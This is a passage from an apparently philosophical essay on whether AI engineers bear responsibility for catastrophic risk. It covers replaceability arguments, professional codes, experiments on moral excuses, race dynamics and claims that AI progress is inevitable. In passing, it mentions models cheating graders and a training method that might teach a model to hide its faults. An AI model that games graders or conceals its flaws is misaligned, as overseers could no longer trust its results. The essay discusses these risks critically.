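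How much an engineer should find out depends on how much she can. Before Anton sells a grader, he can ask a model to try to cheat it, and if he never does, he is to blame for not knowing about an obvious flaw. Ruth can read internal safety results that outsiders never see, so the standard for her is higher. Leila can learn which laboratories her company pays and what they have promised in public, but she can't inspect their training runs. Owen can follow reports of how people misuse agents like his. None of them can find out today whether faster AI research will become self-sustaining. They aren't to blame for not knowing this, but they would be wrong to act as though the answer were certain to be reassuring.

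### What the profession asks

The Code of Ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, gives a more detailed standard of care (ACM, 2018). Under its principle on avoiding harm, professionals should consider the potential effects of their decisions on everyone affected. ACM recognises that well-intended work, including assigned work, can lead to harm. Those responsible must then undo or reduce the harm as far as possible. In the terms used above, this is a duty to repair that doesn't depend on blame.

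ACM also asks professionals to report signs of risk that might result in harm. If leaders do nothing, they may need to "blow the whistle", but only after assessing the situation carefully, since misguided reports can also do harm. An engineer's own ethical judgement should be the final guide to whether she works on an assignment, so Ruth can't answer a critic by saying her manager assigned the project.

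ACM's Code asks for "extraordinary care" in identifying and reducing the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, professionals should reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it. This clearly applies to Ruth's models. Owen might overlook that it also applies to his agent, which becomes more powerful whenever a user connects it to a newer model, even if he hasn't changed the code. Where misuse is predictable, the Code says that the best option may be not to build the system.

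The Code helps Leila less. Most of its guidance concerns the systems that professionals build and the people those systems affect, so it can help her protect her editor's users. It doesn't say how to weigh her company's payments to laboratories, or how likely a catastrophe must be before a project becomes unacceptable. ACM describes the Code as a basis for ethical decisions rather than an algorithm for making them.

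According to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), ACM wants to put computing workers on a par with doctors, lawyers and others who have professional codes. But programmers don't need a licence to practise, as doctors and lawyers generally do. ACM can take action against a member who violates the Code, but a programmer who has never joined can ignore it and keep working.

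## Whether it matters that someone else would build it

Suppose Ruth resigns. Her laboratory has a long list of applicants, and within a few months one of them is working on the same model at the same desk. Ruth might conclude that resigning achieved nothing. She might also conclude that nobody could fairly have blamed her for staying. The full argument looks like this:

1. If Ruth refuses the work, someone else will do it.
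2. That person will do it about as well, about as soon and about as carefully.
3. The swap changes nothing else that matters, such as who does the replacement's old job or what Ruth does next.
4. So her refusal makes little difference to AI risk.
5. People are responsible only for the difference they make.
6. So Ruth is not responsible for what the work leads to.

The first three lines concern replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if this person did not. Someone with good hiring records could test them. Line 6 doesn't follow without line 5, which is a moral claim and can't be tested with any records.

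Andrew Fastow was the chief financial officer of Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, and he went to prison for his part in hiding its losses. He accepted line 4 and rejected line 6. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes him as saying that if he had refused, Enron would have found another finance chief, "but that doesn't excuse it". He compared the excuse to defending a murder on the grounds that someone else would have committed it.

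### What a refusal removes

Suppose Ruth would contribute 100 units of capability work in a year, and her replacement would contribute 80. (The units are invented.) If she refuses the job, the world loses 20 units. That loss is her marginal effect, the difference her work makes given what everyone else does.

This assumes that the replacement was doing nothing relevant before. Suppose instead that he leaves a job at another laboratory, where he produced 50 units, and nobody fills it. If Ruth accepts, the two of them produce 150 units. If she refuses, he produces 80 in the job she turned down, so her refusal reduces the total by 70.

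In general, the amount removed is

D = (W − R) + G − N,

where W is her output in the job, R is the replacement's output there, G is the output lost from the replacement's old job, and N is what she adds to capability work in her next job. The table works through five cases for a single year.

| Case | Work done if she accepts | Work done if she refuses | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The replacement was doing no capability work | 100 | 80 | 20 |
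| He leaves a 50-unit job that stays unfilled | 150 | 80 | 70 |
| The same, but her job is vacant for three months before he starts | 150 | 72.5 | 77.5 |
| He leaves the 50-unit job at once, and she moves to safety work that adds 10 units of capability | 150 | 90 | 60 |
| He leaves the 50-unit job at once, and she takes a 90-unit job at a rival laboratory that nobody else would have filled | 150 | 170 | −20 |

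In the last case, her refusal increases the total. An engineer who leaves one laboratory in protest and joins another may do more capability work than if she had stayed.

If someone does fill the replacement's old job, that person may leave a vacancy too, and so on down a chain of employers. AI development loses a worker if the chain ends with an unfilled job, but only exchanges one worker for another if it ends with a newcomer from another industry. So even if someone would quickly take Ruth's job, we still need to know whether the field as a whole would end up with one person fewer.

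The argument also assumes that the laboratory has a fixed number of jobs. A laboratory that is growing as fast as it can may hire everyone who passes its interviews. In that case the runner-up would be hired whether or not Ruth took the job, so nobody would replace her, and her refusal would remove all 100 units.

An engineer's rare skills make a larger difference only to the extent that she is better than the next best person available. If Ruth is brilliant and so are twenty applicants, she is easy to replace. If only a few people can do the work and the best one available would produce 30 units to her 100, her refusal removes 70, even before counting any chain of vacancies. Employers also take longer to fill such jobs. The delay matters more than usual if each AI model helps build the next, because late work also delays whatever depends on it.

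The units so far have measured only the quantity of work. If Anton quits and his successor sells graders that a model can cheat, the laboratories may get models that are slightly less capable and also less honest. An engineer therefore has a better argument for staying if her likely replacement would be less careful than if the replacement would be identical. But she has to actually be more careful, and her employer may not reward it.

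The cases of Leila and Owen show that replacing a worker is different from replacing a product. Leila's company could probably hire another product engineer, and if it couldn't, some of its customers would switch to a rival editor that pays the same laboratories. Nobody would hire a successor for Owen, since his project has no payroll. If he stopped, the project might decay without a maintainer, but many of his users would move to another free coding agent, so his product may be easy to replace even though his labour is hard to replace.

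An estimate of the harm from an engineer's work should therefore start from her marginal effect rather than her whole output. For most engineers, this will make the estimate smaller, but rarely zero.

### Glover, Parfit and Williams on making no difference

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because someone else would take it if he didn't. Glover separates this excuse from a similar one, that a person's contribution is too small to matter.

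Glover rejects the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagines a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each with a plate of a hundred beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each steals one villager's lunch. The bandits later feel guilty, so on their next raid each takes a single bean from every plate. No bandit makes a difference that any villager could notice, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that when a hundred such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each person has caused a hundredth of it. By the same reasoning, Leila can't treat her share of a laboratory's revenue as nothing because the laboratory would never notice its absence.

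But this doesn't answer the weapons scientist. If another bandit would take the same beans, a bandit who stayed at home wouldn't save anyone's lunch. Glover thinks that someone who judges acts by their consequences can then look only at side effects. A refusal may encourage other people to refuse, and taking part may make the next bad job easier to accept. Ruth's colleagues would notice if she left and explained why. Leaving could also do harm, if the people most worried about safety all left and the rest became less cautious.

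Derek Parfit's chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", from his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984), offers support for both sides. One of the mistakes is to credit each person with an equal share of what a group achieves. In his example, four people standing on a platform can save a hundred trapped miners, and four are already on their way. A fifth person could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If she counted her share of the rescue, joining would seem to save twenty lives and going elsewhere only ten. But the miners will live without her help, so she should go elsewhere. This supports the arithmetic above, which counts Ruth's marginal effect rather than her share of the total.

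Another mistake is to look only at the effects of single acts. If two people shoot the same man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, neither shooter made a difference to whether he died. But it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. He says the same of a thousand torturers who each press a button that raises a thousand victims' pain by an amount too small to feel. Each of them acts wrongly because together they inflict agony.

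The case of the two shooters is a serious problem for line 5 of the replaceability argument, but it doesn't quite show that a replaceable engineer does wrong. Parfit limits the guilty group to the smallest set of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, so that uninvolved people don't become guilty by being added to it. Both shooters have fired, but Ruth's replacement has only applied for the job. A group that includes everyone who would take her job contains people who have done nothing yet, but without them the group might not have been able to prevent the harm. Parfit's principle fits best when the people already working on a model could stop it together, and less well when many equally good applicants could replace them.

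Bernard Williams gives a different kind of reason in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George is a newly qualified chemist in poor health who can't find work, and his family is suffering as a result. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George objects to such research, though his wife sees nothing particularly wrong with it. The colleague replies that refusing won't close the laboratory, and that the job will go to a man with no such scruples who would pursue the research more enthusiastically.

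If only consequences count, George should obviously take the job, because his family would have an income and the research would go more slowly. Williams thinks this answer is wrong. He also objects to how easily the theory reaches it, because it treats George's deepest convictions as one more preference to trade against everyone else's. For Williams, people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, distinct from any they have for what others will do if they don't step in. Someone who gives up his convictions whenever other people's plans make it useful to do so has lost his integrity.

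A critic can answer that George's integrity does little for anyone killed by the weapons his rival develops faster. The critic might add that people who could be targets have reason to want the slower chemist in the job, even if they don't share George's convictions. The disagreement is about whether the fact that the acts would be George's own can outweigh a real difference to the victims. That fact seems to count for something, but probably not always enough.

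George's case applies only to some AI engineers. If Ruth thinks her laboratory's research is good on balance, she can keep doing it without betraying any conviction. Williams's point applies to her if she thinks the research ought to stop but works on it anyway because others would. The colleague's best argument for George taking the job was that he would work more slowly than his rival. That argument is weaker for Ruth, because her laboratory hires and promotes people for being fast.

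### How people judge someone who is easy to replace

Psychologists have tested whether replaceability affects ordinary judgments of responsibility. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) described a village where building a ship takes a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor. Participants saw the three people who had built a ship and how many others in each trade could have stepped in. They rated each builder's responsibility for the ship from 0 to 100. Half the participants judged gears in a machine instead, with spare gears in place of spare workers. Each of the three experiments had 100 participants.

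The model that the researchers tested starts with the chance that at least one replacement would have been available:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

where each p is the chance that one particular person would have stepped in. With three possible replacements who are each 75% likely to help, the chance is about 98%. With three who are each 25% likely, it is about 58%. So a long list of qualified people means less if most of them would turn the job down.

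The first experiment varied only the number of replacements. In the fitted model, a craftsperson the village could certainly have replaced would score about 28 points lower than one it could not have replaced at all (95% interval 19 to 38). The first replacement made the largest difference. When the second experiment also varied how busy the replacements were, the estimated effect fell to 13 points (95% interval 1 to 24). In the third, which also varied how busy the builders had been, it was 16 points (95% interval 9 to 22).

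These effects are fairly consistent, but they give little support to the claim that a replaceable person isn't responsible. In the first experiment, even a craftsperson who was certain to be replaced would get a rating of about 60 out of 100. A sizeable minority of participants seemed to ignore replacements. A model based only on each person's contribution best fit the ratings of 18 of the 50 people who judged craftspeople in the first experiment, 17 in the second and 10 in the third.

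The results for gears suggest that people were rating causal responsibility rather than blame, because spare parts lowered a gear's rating too, and people don't blame gears. Wu and Gerstenberg describe their model as one of causal responsibility, and they note that moral responsibility also depends on a person's intentions and character. They expect blame for bad outcomes to fall as replaceability rises, but they did not test this, since every ship in the experiments was a success. They also note that people tend to judge blame more extremely than praise. Their experiments assumed that any replacement would do the job equally well, which is one of the premises an engineer would have to check.

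### What people do when they can use the excuse

Other experiments have tested whether people behave worse when they can tell themselves that the harm will happen anyway. In the best known, Armin Falk and Nora Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013), people in Bonn could take money in exchange for the death of a laboratory mouse. The mice were healthy, but laboratories had no use for them and would otherwise have killed them. The experimenters kept alive those that participants saved. In one version, each person chose alone between €10 and a mouse's life. In another, a buyer and a seller bargained over €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal.

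*Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) reports Falk and Szech's main result. Of the people deciding alone, 46.0% (57 of 124) took the €10, while 72.2% of sellers in the two-person market (26 of 36) were willing to accept €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. A common explanation is that traders tell themselves someone else will make the deal if they don't.

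That explanation doesn't fit the two-person market, where either trader could save the mouse by refusing, so neither was replaceable. It better fits the larger market that Falk and Szech also ran. Another problem is that people who decided alone did so once, while traders bargained over ten rounds. Bartling and colleagues varied trading and repetition separately, using a different moral choice. Participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves, or the experimenters would give 60 francs to pay for surgery for a leprosy patient in India.

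| Share willing to accept 10 francs or less | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding outside a market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The market made almost no difference in a single round and no statistically significant difference over ten, but repetition made a large difference. The ten-round figures use each person's lowest price in any round, which gives people ten chances to act selfishly. When the researchers used each person's median price instead, the effect of repetition was smaller but remained. They suggest that behaving well in one round may make people feel entitled to behave worse in another. The famous mouse result is therefore weak evidence about replaceability.

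A later experiment by Falk and colleagues tested the excuse more directly. It put 128 people into groups of eight and assigned each group eight mice. Each person chose privately whether to take €10, and if anyone in the group took it, all eight mice died. Someone who expected at least one of the other seven to take the money could reason that the mice would die anyway. In the groups, 58.6% of people took the money, compared with 46.0% of the 124 people who each decided alone about one mouse. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 25 if the group setting had no effect. The people deciding alone match the 2013 experiment in number and result, so they may well be the same people, in which case the two studies are not independent.

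The people who thought their own choice was least likely to matter were also the most likely to take the money. The researchers asked about these beliefs after the choice, when people had a reason to find an excuse, so the beliefs may not have driven the behaviour. A second experiment with donations to a children's cancer charity found the same gap between groups and individuals. In a version where people chose in turn, almost nobody gave up the money after learning that someone before them had taken it.

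A single experiment of this kind is a weak guide. *Competition and moral behavior*, a meta-analysis of 45 experimental designs that all tested the same question, found that results varied a great deal with the design. The variation between designs was about 1.6 times the average standard error of their estimates. The meta-analysis studied competition rather than replacement, but the same caution applies to the experiment with mice.

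These experiments measure what people think and do, which doesn't settle what Ruth ought to do, because people can be wrong, especially when they are paid for it. Almost half the participants in Bonn were willing to have a healthy mouse killed for €10, but that doesn't show it was right. Falk and colleagues also describe doctors at Auschwitz who justified selecting prisoners for death by saying that the killing would go on without them. That prediction was probably correct. The research does give Ruth a reason to distrust her own reasoning, since the belief that others would do it anyway is convenient for anyone who wants to take the money.

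### Companies and countries in a race

Companies and governments use the same argument. In 2016, as Falk and colleagues recount, members of the British parliament wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia after allegations of war crimes in Yemen. Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, answered that other Western countries would quickly take over the sales and care less about humanitarian law. An AI laboratory that worries about catastrophe can similarly argue that if it stops, a less careful rival will take the lead, and the laboratory will lose its chance to set a better example or argue for good regulation.

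Someone else might build the tools anyway, but the effect of a company stopping differs from the effect of an engineer quitting. A frontier laboratory has only a handful of possible replacements, and they react to what it does. Suppose two laboratories each produce 100 units of capability work a year, partly because each fears the other. If one stops and its rival slows to 70, the total falls by 130, which is more than the laboratory that stopped was producing. If the rival instead hires its staff, takes over its customers and grows to 140, the total falls by only 60. People who defend staying in the race usually have the second case in mind. They would need to show why the first case is less likely, given that they also say the race forces everyone to hurry.

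Unlike an engineer, a company can also offer to slow down if its rivals do, ask governments to impose limits on them all, or refuse particular kinds of work while staying in business. So even if it would be useless for one company to stop on its own, that does little to justify working as fast as it can.

The mouse groups show how the argument can become true because people act on it. Given how many people took the money, the chance that seven others would all refuse was about 0.2%, so each person was almost right to think that refusing was pointless. Every mouse in every group died. Yet Falk and colleagues estimated that the deaths of the eight mice were as bad for the average participant as losing about €71, while the most anyone could gain was €10. On their assumptions, the average participant would have been far better off if everyone had refused. The heads of several laboratories can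 end up in the same position if each thinks that a slower race would be safer but treats the others' speed as fixed.

Countries have a stronger version of the excuse, because no authority above them can make all of them stop, and one government may not be able to see what another's laboratories are doing. But they also have treaties and inspections, which competing companies mostly don't, though it's uncertain whether these would work for AI. It isn't reasonable for a government to refuse to seek an agreement because it assumes the other side will never agree, and then use the lack of an agreement as an excuse.

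In an online debate about Anthropic, a critic of the company compared racing to build a technology that could cause extinction with murder. Another participant objected that a murder victim would otherwise have lived, whereas if one company stops building advanced AI, another may build it and everyone may die anyway. The critic answered that other people's plans to murder Bob do not permit anyone else to try to murder him in a way that is slightly less likely to succeed. The participant replied that a surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a patient with a deadly illness. That comparison shows why consequences matter, but it treats the other companies' plans as fixed, like an illness the patient already has. The critic thought governments could stop the largest training runs if they chose to.

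An engineer shouldn't justify her own job with an argument about what her country should do. "China will build it if we don't" is at most a reason for the United States to keep some AI research going. It doesn't follow that the research needs Ruth or has to go as fast as possible. Her decision could change her laboratory's work by 20 or 70 units without changing which country is ahead.

### Is the course of technology fixed?

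The most sweeping version of the argument comes from the founders of Mechanize, a start-up in Anton's line of business that aims to automate all work, starting with coding. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which will reach the bottom whatever obstacles people put in its way. The essay, which ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, concludes that AI that fully replaces human workers is coming, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so.

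Their main evidence is that inventors keep making the same discoveries independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult both found the modern way to make aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each built a jet engine in the late 1930s. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Societies that had no contact also developed similar technologies. When the Aztecs and the Spanish met in 1519, both had irrigation, currency and cities laid out in grids. On this view, each invention becomes almost inevitable once its prerequisites exist.

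Barnett and colleagues also try to explain the apparent exceptions. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do much the same job, but nuclear weapons had no substitute, and several countries built them. In their view, human cloning hasn't happened because it would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They argue that technologies that offer large and quick advantages get built, and that advanced AI would offer the largest of all.

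There is good evidence that a useful invention rarely depends on one person for long, but weaker evidence that nobody's choices matter. A list of inventions that several people made independently leaves out those that people could have made but didn't. And although several countries have built nuclear weapons, many others with the means to build them have not.

The larger problem is timing. Even if full automation is certain to come, it can matter a great deal whether it comes before or after people know how to control it. The essay accepts that people can delay a technology, and its own example from AI shows a delay of about two years. It estimates that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Two years is short in the history of technology, but it could be most of the time available to someone trying to finish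 safety tests or pass a law before the next model arrives.

Inevitability is therefore not enough to justify speeding up automation. Death is inevitable too, and doctors still try to postpone it. Barnett and colleagues also have to claim that full automation is good and that sooner is better, and they do, citing medical cures and enormous wealth. An engineer who shares that optimism has a reason to join them that doesn't depend on whether someone else would do the work, but one who fears a catastrophe can't justify joining them by inevitability alone.

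Critics also reply that a few people have made many of the key advances. In the debate about Anthropic, one participant observed that breakthroughs at AI laboratories often came from a small team whose approach was unpopular until it worked. The participant gave the example of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model, and doubted that someone else would have had the same success a month later. Another thought that advanced AI could plausibly arrive five to ten years later if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stopped, and pointed out that rivals invested heavily in reasoning models only after OpenAI had shown that they worked. These are guesses, but they get some support from Anthropic's worry that METR's unredacted evidence would help its rivals, which would make little sense if those rivals were about to discover everything themselves.

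Nobody can check what would have happened if an engineer had chosen differently. A machine-learning researcher who gave up capability work about ten years ago wrote in the same debate that he had several good ideas years before others did. He still couldn't say how much his departure had changed, because he might have carried them out badly or spent his time on his bad ideas instead. Another essay, *human agency at stake*, accepts that automation is inevitable and objects to histories that give too much weight to the will and wisdom of powerful individuals and too little to impersonal forces.

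If a few researchers account for most of the progress, as the reply about key people claims, most researchers account for very little, and the typical engineer is easier to replace than she would be if progress were spread evenly. Ruth should take the reply seriously if she is one of the few people pursuing an approach that others have dismissed, but Barnett and colleagues are closer to the truth about her if she is one of two hundred people improving a method that every laboratory already uses.

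She may have more influence over what kind of technology arrives than over whether it arrives. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects total determinism and argues that people can speed up some technologies relative to others. This applies even to engineers who are easy to replace. If Anton stopped selling graders, the laboratories would buy them from someone else. But if he makes one that models can't easily cheat, a laboratory that buys it has less reason to look for a worse one.

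## Acknowledging a risk and accepting an expected harm

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him but had not left the company. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, under human control.

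Many people found this hard to make sense of. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, treated the estimate as a threat, at least in his title. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, describes readers who thought the belief must be fake, since anyone who really held it would be bombing data centres instead of posting online. He replies that many researchers do believe it and have been writing about it since the mid-2000s. Both reactions run together claims that an engineer could make separately:

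1. AI development carries a serious risk of catastrophe.
2. My work contributes to that development.
3. My work raises the risk compared with what would otherwise happen.
4. My work is net harmful in expectation, because its expected harms are greater than its expected benefits.
5. I believe this and carry on regardless.

Hubinger's estimate supports only claim 1. Even claim 5 would not amount to a threat, because someone who threatens a harm declares a willingness to bring it about.

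### What each step needs

A critic who moves from claim 1 to claim 2 has to show that the engineer's work contributes in some way to AI development. A programmer who writes payroll software can accept claim 1 and deny claim 2. None of the four engineers can do that, not even Leila, who contributes almost nothing but money.

Claim 3 needs two more premises. The contribution has to change the risk, after allowing for anyone who would have done the work instead, and the change has to be an increase. A fire engineer contributes to a chemical plant but makes an explosion less likely. Someone who tests models for deception at Ruth's laboratory may be in the same position, even if the laboratory couldn't release its models without those tests.

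Claim 4 adds a comparison with benefits. An engineer could admit that her work slightly raises the risk of catastrophe and still think that the medicines it leads to outweigh that risk. Claim 4 can also be true when claim 3 is false. A tool might not affect the risk of catastrophe but still do enough ordinary damage, such as putting people out of work, to outweigh its benefits.

The last step depends on what the engineer believes. A critic may be right that Ruth's work is net harmful, but if Ruth thinks otherwise, claim 5 is false of her. She might still be to blame for not knowing better, but that is a different charge. Critics often argue for claim 4 and then accuse her of claim 5, as though she agreed with them.

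A syndicated article that NDTV carried in September 2026 gives three reasons why people who fear extinction keep building AI. Some think the benefits outweigh the risk, which denies claim 4 but does not necessarily deny claim 3. Others think nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, and still others think a less responsible rival would build it first. Those two reasons are meant to deny claim 3. Each of the three reasons needs its own evidence, and an engineer who switches between them when criticized hasn't defended any of them.

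The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, in late 2025 to help Anthropic design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gives a double-digit probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's future. He thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing the disaster or playing an important part in it. He still judges the company net positive in expectation, because it can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as studying the most capable models and sharing evidence of danger, and he thinks these outweigh its contribution to the AI race.

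This position is consistent. A pilot who takes over a damaged plane may be flying it when it crashes and still have made a crash less likely. Carlsmith can't, however, use the common defence of granting claim 3 and pointing to the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence, because he doesn't think they currently justify the risk of developing it. He thinks the only viable justification is that someone else might develop it anyway. His case for Anthropic therefore depends on denying claim 3, and he admits he is less sure than he would like that the company does more good than harm.

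One commenter replied that the post reads like a full justification for not taking the job. Another reader answered that Carlsmith weighs the objections differently, which seems right but leaves open whether he weighs them correctly. Samin, a critic of Anthropic, disputes the weighing. He writes that dozens of people do capability work there because they think it is net positive for the company to be at the frontier, though they would refuse such work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He thinks they are wrong about the effect, and their sincerity doesn't settle whether he is right.

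Carlsmith also thinks some people's work at Anthropic could be good even if the company were net harmful, and gives Hubinger's safety work as an example. But he accepts that, as a first approximation, people who join an institution should expect to strengthen whatever it is already doing. Ruth's work fits that default better than Hubinger's because it helps make the next model more capable, which is what her laboratory is already doing.

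### The chance of harm and the expected effect

"My work is probably good" and "my work is good on average" sound alike, and an engineer can easily slide from one to the other. Suppose there is a 75% chance that her work lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 units and a 25% chance that it raises it by 4. The average change is

0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × 4 = −0.5,

so her work lowers the risk by half a unit. If the bad case is 8 instead of 4, the same sum gives +0.5, and her work raises the risk. She is just as likely to be helping as before.

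| Good case | Bad case | Average change in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 75% chance of lowering risk by 2 | 25% chance of raising it by 4 | −0.5 |
| 75% chance of lowering risk by 2 | 25% chance of raising it by 8 | +0.5 |
| 40% chance of lowering risk by 3 | 60% chance of raising it by 1 | −0.6 |

In the last row, the work is more likely to do harm than good, but it still lowers the risk on average. If the bad case has probability q, the work raises the expected risk when the bad case adds more than (1 − q)/q times as much risk as the good case removes. That ratio is 3 when q is 25% and 9 when q is 10%.

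The employee who defended capability work at Anthropic saw about a 25% chance that it was a "horrible mistake" and immensely harmful for the world. This is consistent with the employee's belief that the work lowers the risk overall if the benefit in the good case is more than a third as large as the harm in the bad case. The employee didn't say how large the benefit would be. This omission matters because a 75% chance of a modest benefit would not outweigh a 25% chance of an immense harm.

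The remaining 75% may include cases where the work makes no difference. Suppose these account for 35 points, which is plausible for one engineer among many. That leaves a 40% chance of doing good, and the good case now has to be more than five-eighths as good as the bad case is bad for the expected benefit to exceed the expected harm. An engineer who gives a single probability of being wrong has usually left out the possibility that the work makes little difference.

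It's also unclear what the 25% refers to. It could be the chance that this employee chose the wrong job, or the chance that Anthropic's strategy of staying at the frontier is wrong. In the second case, if the employee is wrong, so is every colleague who reasons the same way. Among a thousand such people, there would be about a 75% chance that nearly all are helping and a 25% chance that nearly all are making things worse, rather than a split of 750 who help and 250 who do harm.

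The employee thought that capability work at other laboratories was probably quite bad for the world. By that standard, Ruth's work could be good or bad depending on who employs her. Anton sells the same graders to several laboratories, so some of his sales would do good and others harm, and he would have to add up the effects of all of them to judge his work.

### Amodei's 25%

At a conference in September 2025, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". NDTV gives his range as 10 to 25%.

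Amodei's number and the employee's are similar in size, but they measure different things. Amodei was estimating how AI as a whole will turn out, which bears on claim 1. The employee was estimating the chance that a particular choice made things worse, which bears on claims 3 and 4. We can't tell from Amodei's estimate whether his work raises or lowers the risk, because we would also need to know the chance of disaster without that work. If the chance is 25% with Anthropic and would be 27% without it, the company lowers the risk by two percentage points, but if it would be 23% without it, the company raises the risk by the same amount.

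This comparison is easy to skip. In *A mistake too critical of Anthropic specifically*, awestover recalls arguing that Amodei puts the chance of extinction at around 25%, that he is working to build superintelligence, and that this is "not good". In the same notes, awestover now calls it a mistake to have criticized Anthropic in particular, partly because the company at least has a safety team. A safety team is some evidence about claim 3, but it doesn't show that the company lowers the risk overall.

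Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that there is a one-in-ten chance the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The comparison is a fair judgement on the industry, since no airline could sell tickets at that level of risk. But it doesn't show whether an individual Boeing mechanic's work makes a crash more likely. Axios also notes that people inside an AI laboratory may use "10%" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders are then likely to assume the number reflects more knowledge than it does.

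### Matuschak's inquiry

Andy Matuschak is a patron-funded independent researcher who designs experimental software interfaces. In 2023 he had an idea for a reading tool built on a language model and wondered whether he should pursue it. In *Ethics of AI-based invention*, Matuschak (2023) writes that AI could do extraordinary good and, plausibly, more harm than any other invention of his lifetime. He would not feel comfortable working on AI capabilities directly. His position is therefore closest to Leila's.

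In his working notes, *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?* (2023), he says he wants to see artificial general intelligence, but more slowly or more carefully. He then asks whether designing and discussing such systems makes the problem worse, and whether it makes it "worse enough" that he has a duty to stop. The first question is whether claim 3 is true. The second depends on how much harm an engineer may do before she has to stop, which none of the five claims settles.

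A friend told Matuschak that he wasn't important enough for his work to matter. Matuschak thought this was basically right about his direct effect. But young designers look up to him, other people copy his work, and successful copies attract investors who mostly want to go faster. He concluded that these indirect effects add up to more harm than he had first assumed, and that any project he made public would have to meet a high standard.

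He never quantified any of this. He committed to publishing AI-based work only if it was likely to bring significant social benefit, and to avoiding both hype and systems likely to displace jobs directly, serve as weapons or cause disastrous accidents. He accepted that this ruled out self-driving cars for the time being, despite the number of people who die in road accidents. He judged the reading tool acceptable "for now", though he noticed a hint of motivated reasoning in himself.

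Matuschak accepts claims 1 and 2 and takes claim 3 seriously without estimating its size. He limits his work so that claim 4 is less likely to be true of it. This is a reasonable way to act without an estimate, but it's easier for an independent designer than for Ruth, whose employer chooses the project. He also wrote his essay in the months after GPT-4 came out, when an interface designer had less reason to think about AI systems that do AI research.

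### What "accepting" a harm can mean

Critics sometimes say that engineers like these have "accepted" a chance of killing everyone. Philosophers distinguish accepting something from believing it. Cohen (1992), in *An essay on belief and acceptance*, defines believing something as being disposed to feel that it is true when one thinks about it, and accepting it as adopting a policy of reasoning from it in some setting, even if it doesn't feel true. People can choose what to accept, but they can't believe things at will. Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, gives the example of a defensive captain in American football who isn't sure the other side will run up the middle, but accepts that they will and lines up his players accordingly.

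Bratman (1992) argues in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context and not in another. Beliefs should fit together into one picture of the world, but what a person accepts at work needn't match what she accepts at home. In one example, contractors give price ranges for their parts of a building project. The person planning it doesn't want to run out of money, so he accepts that each price will come in at the top of its range, even though he may not believe that every contractor will charge the maximum.

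Suppose Ruth says that there is a 5% chance her training method will teach the next model to hide its faults. If someone says she has accepted that harm, they could mean any of these things:

- She concedes the number. A colleague asks for her estimate, and she gives it.
- She uses the number in deliberation. She plans her tests and the release date on the basis that there is a 5% chance of hidden faults. This is acceptance in Cohen's and Bratman's sense.
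- She endorses the trade. She judges that the method's benefits are worth a 5% chance of that harm.

Ruth commits herself to very little by conceding the number. Using it may be the most responsible thing she can do, since people plan around dangers in order to prevent them. Only the third meaning, endorsing the trade, involves approval, and a person can endorse a trade without having estimated the risk. In July 2025, Elon Musk said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to AI perhaps not turning out well, because he would at least like to be alive to see it. His remark is closer to resignation than to any of the three meanings.

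So an engineer who acknowledges that AI is dangerous has usually given an estimate for claim 1. She has accepted an expected harm from her own work only if she uses an estimate for claim 4 to decide what to do, or judges the harm worth causing. Whether that judgement could be right depends on when people may expose others to risk, which is a later question.

### Is the distinction an evasion?

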